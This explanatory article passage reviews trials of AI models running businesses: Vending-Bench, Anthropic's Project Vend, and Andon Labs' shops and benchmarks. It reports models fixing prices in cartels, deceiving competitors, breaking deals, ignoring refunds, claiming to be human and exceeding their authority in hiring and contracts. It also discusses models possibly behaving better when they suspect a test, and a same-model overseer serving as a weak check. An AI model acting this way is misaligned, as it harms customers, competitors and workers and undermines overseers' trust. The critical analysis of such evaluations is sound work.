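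The score doesn't depend on how a model makes its money, and the instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. In a version where several models compete, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive behaviour, but also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that the old tactics returned with Claude Fable 5, which formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

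Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest, reported that summer, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Claude Opus 5 also ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

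A manager who did these things in a real American company could end the year with more money but face a criminal charge for price-fixing. Opus 4.8 may therefore have been the better manager despite its lower score. Ranking models by profit alone introduces outcome bias. The test would be more informative if it reported breaches of law and contract alongside the balance, or disqualified runs that contained them.

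One objection to these tests is that the models may know the situations aren't real. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that current models have "a pretty good grasp" of their situation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. He is right that this uncertainty is a reason not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation, but it is equally a reason not to rely on good behaviour there, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

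### Project Vend

Tests in real shops avoid part of this problem. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

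The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, such as a constant display of what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on and that the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it quoted them to customers.

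Adding an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. The two systems also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. That makes Cash a poor check on Claudius, just as a second officer is a poor check on the first when both rely on the same faulty record.

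People had to step in repeatedly:

- Claudius and Cash were about to agree a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.
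- In a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with electing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the role to Cash.

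Claudius also had no access to a payment system, so a human had to be involved in every purchase, and this prior approval limited the damage. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom, it ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. In Anthropic's own test, the customers were employees who had partly grown tired of tricking it, so the improvement in profits may overstate how well the shop would do among strangers.

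### Shops with human employees

In 2026, Andon Labs put a Claude-based system called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and responsibility for two human employees. The shop's three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, so rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

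Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed the applicants and hired the staff. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

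Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for the human staff, although it advertises a business with no human decision-makers. It is less clear how often people intervene. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. The post responds to a reader who asked for logs separating human decisions from the system's. A system's description of its own independence can't replace such logs, because it doesn't show which decisions Luna made or whom to ask about a bad one.

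A café in Stockholm run by Mona, another Andon Labs system, had a better start. The optimistic headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is based on the first two weeks, when curiosity about an AI manager may have attracted many of the customers.

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent businesses and compete for real profits. Eight of the businesses on display in early December 2026, including one selling letters from Santa Claus and one selling funeral programmes, had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 between them. These eight may not be typical, but their combined loss contrasts with the profits in the simulation.

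Many new businesses run by people also lose money at first, and none of these trials gave a human manager the same shop and budget. Andon Labs could open pairs of similar shops, with a person running one and an AI running the other. It would need many pairs, because a shop's location could easily affect its results more than its manager does.
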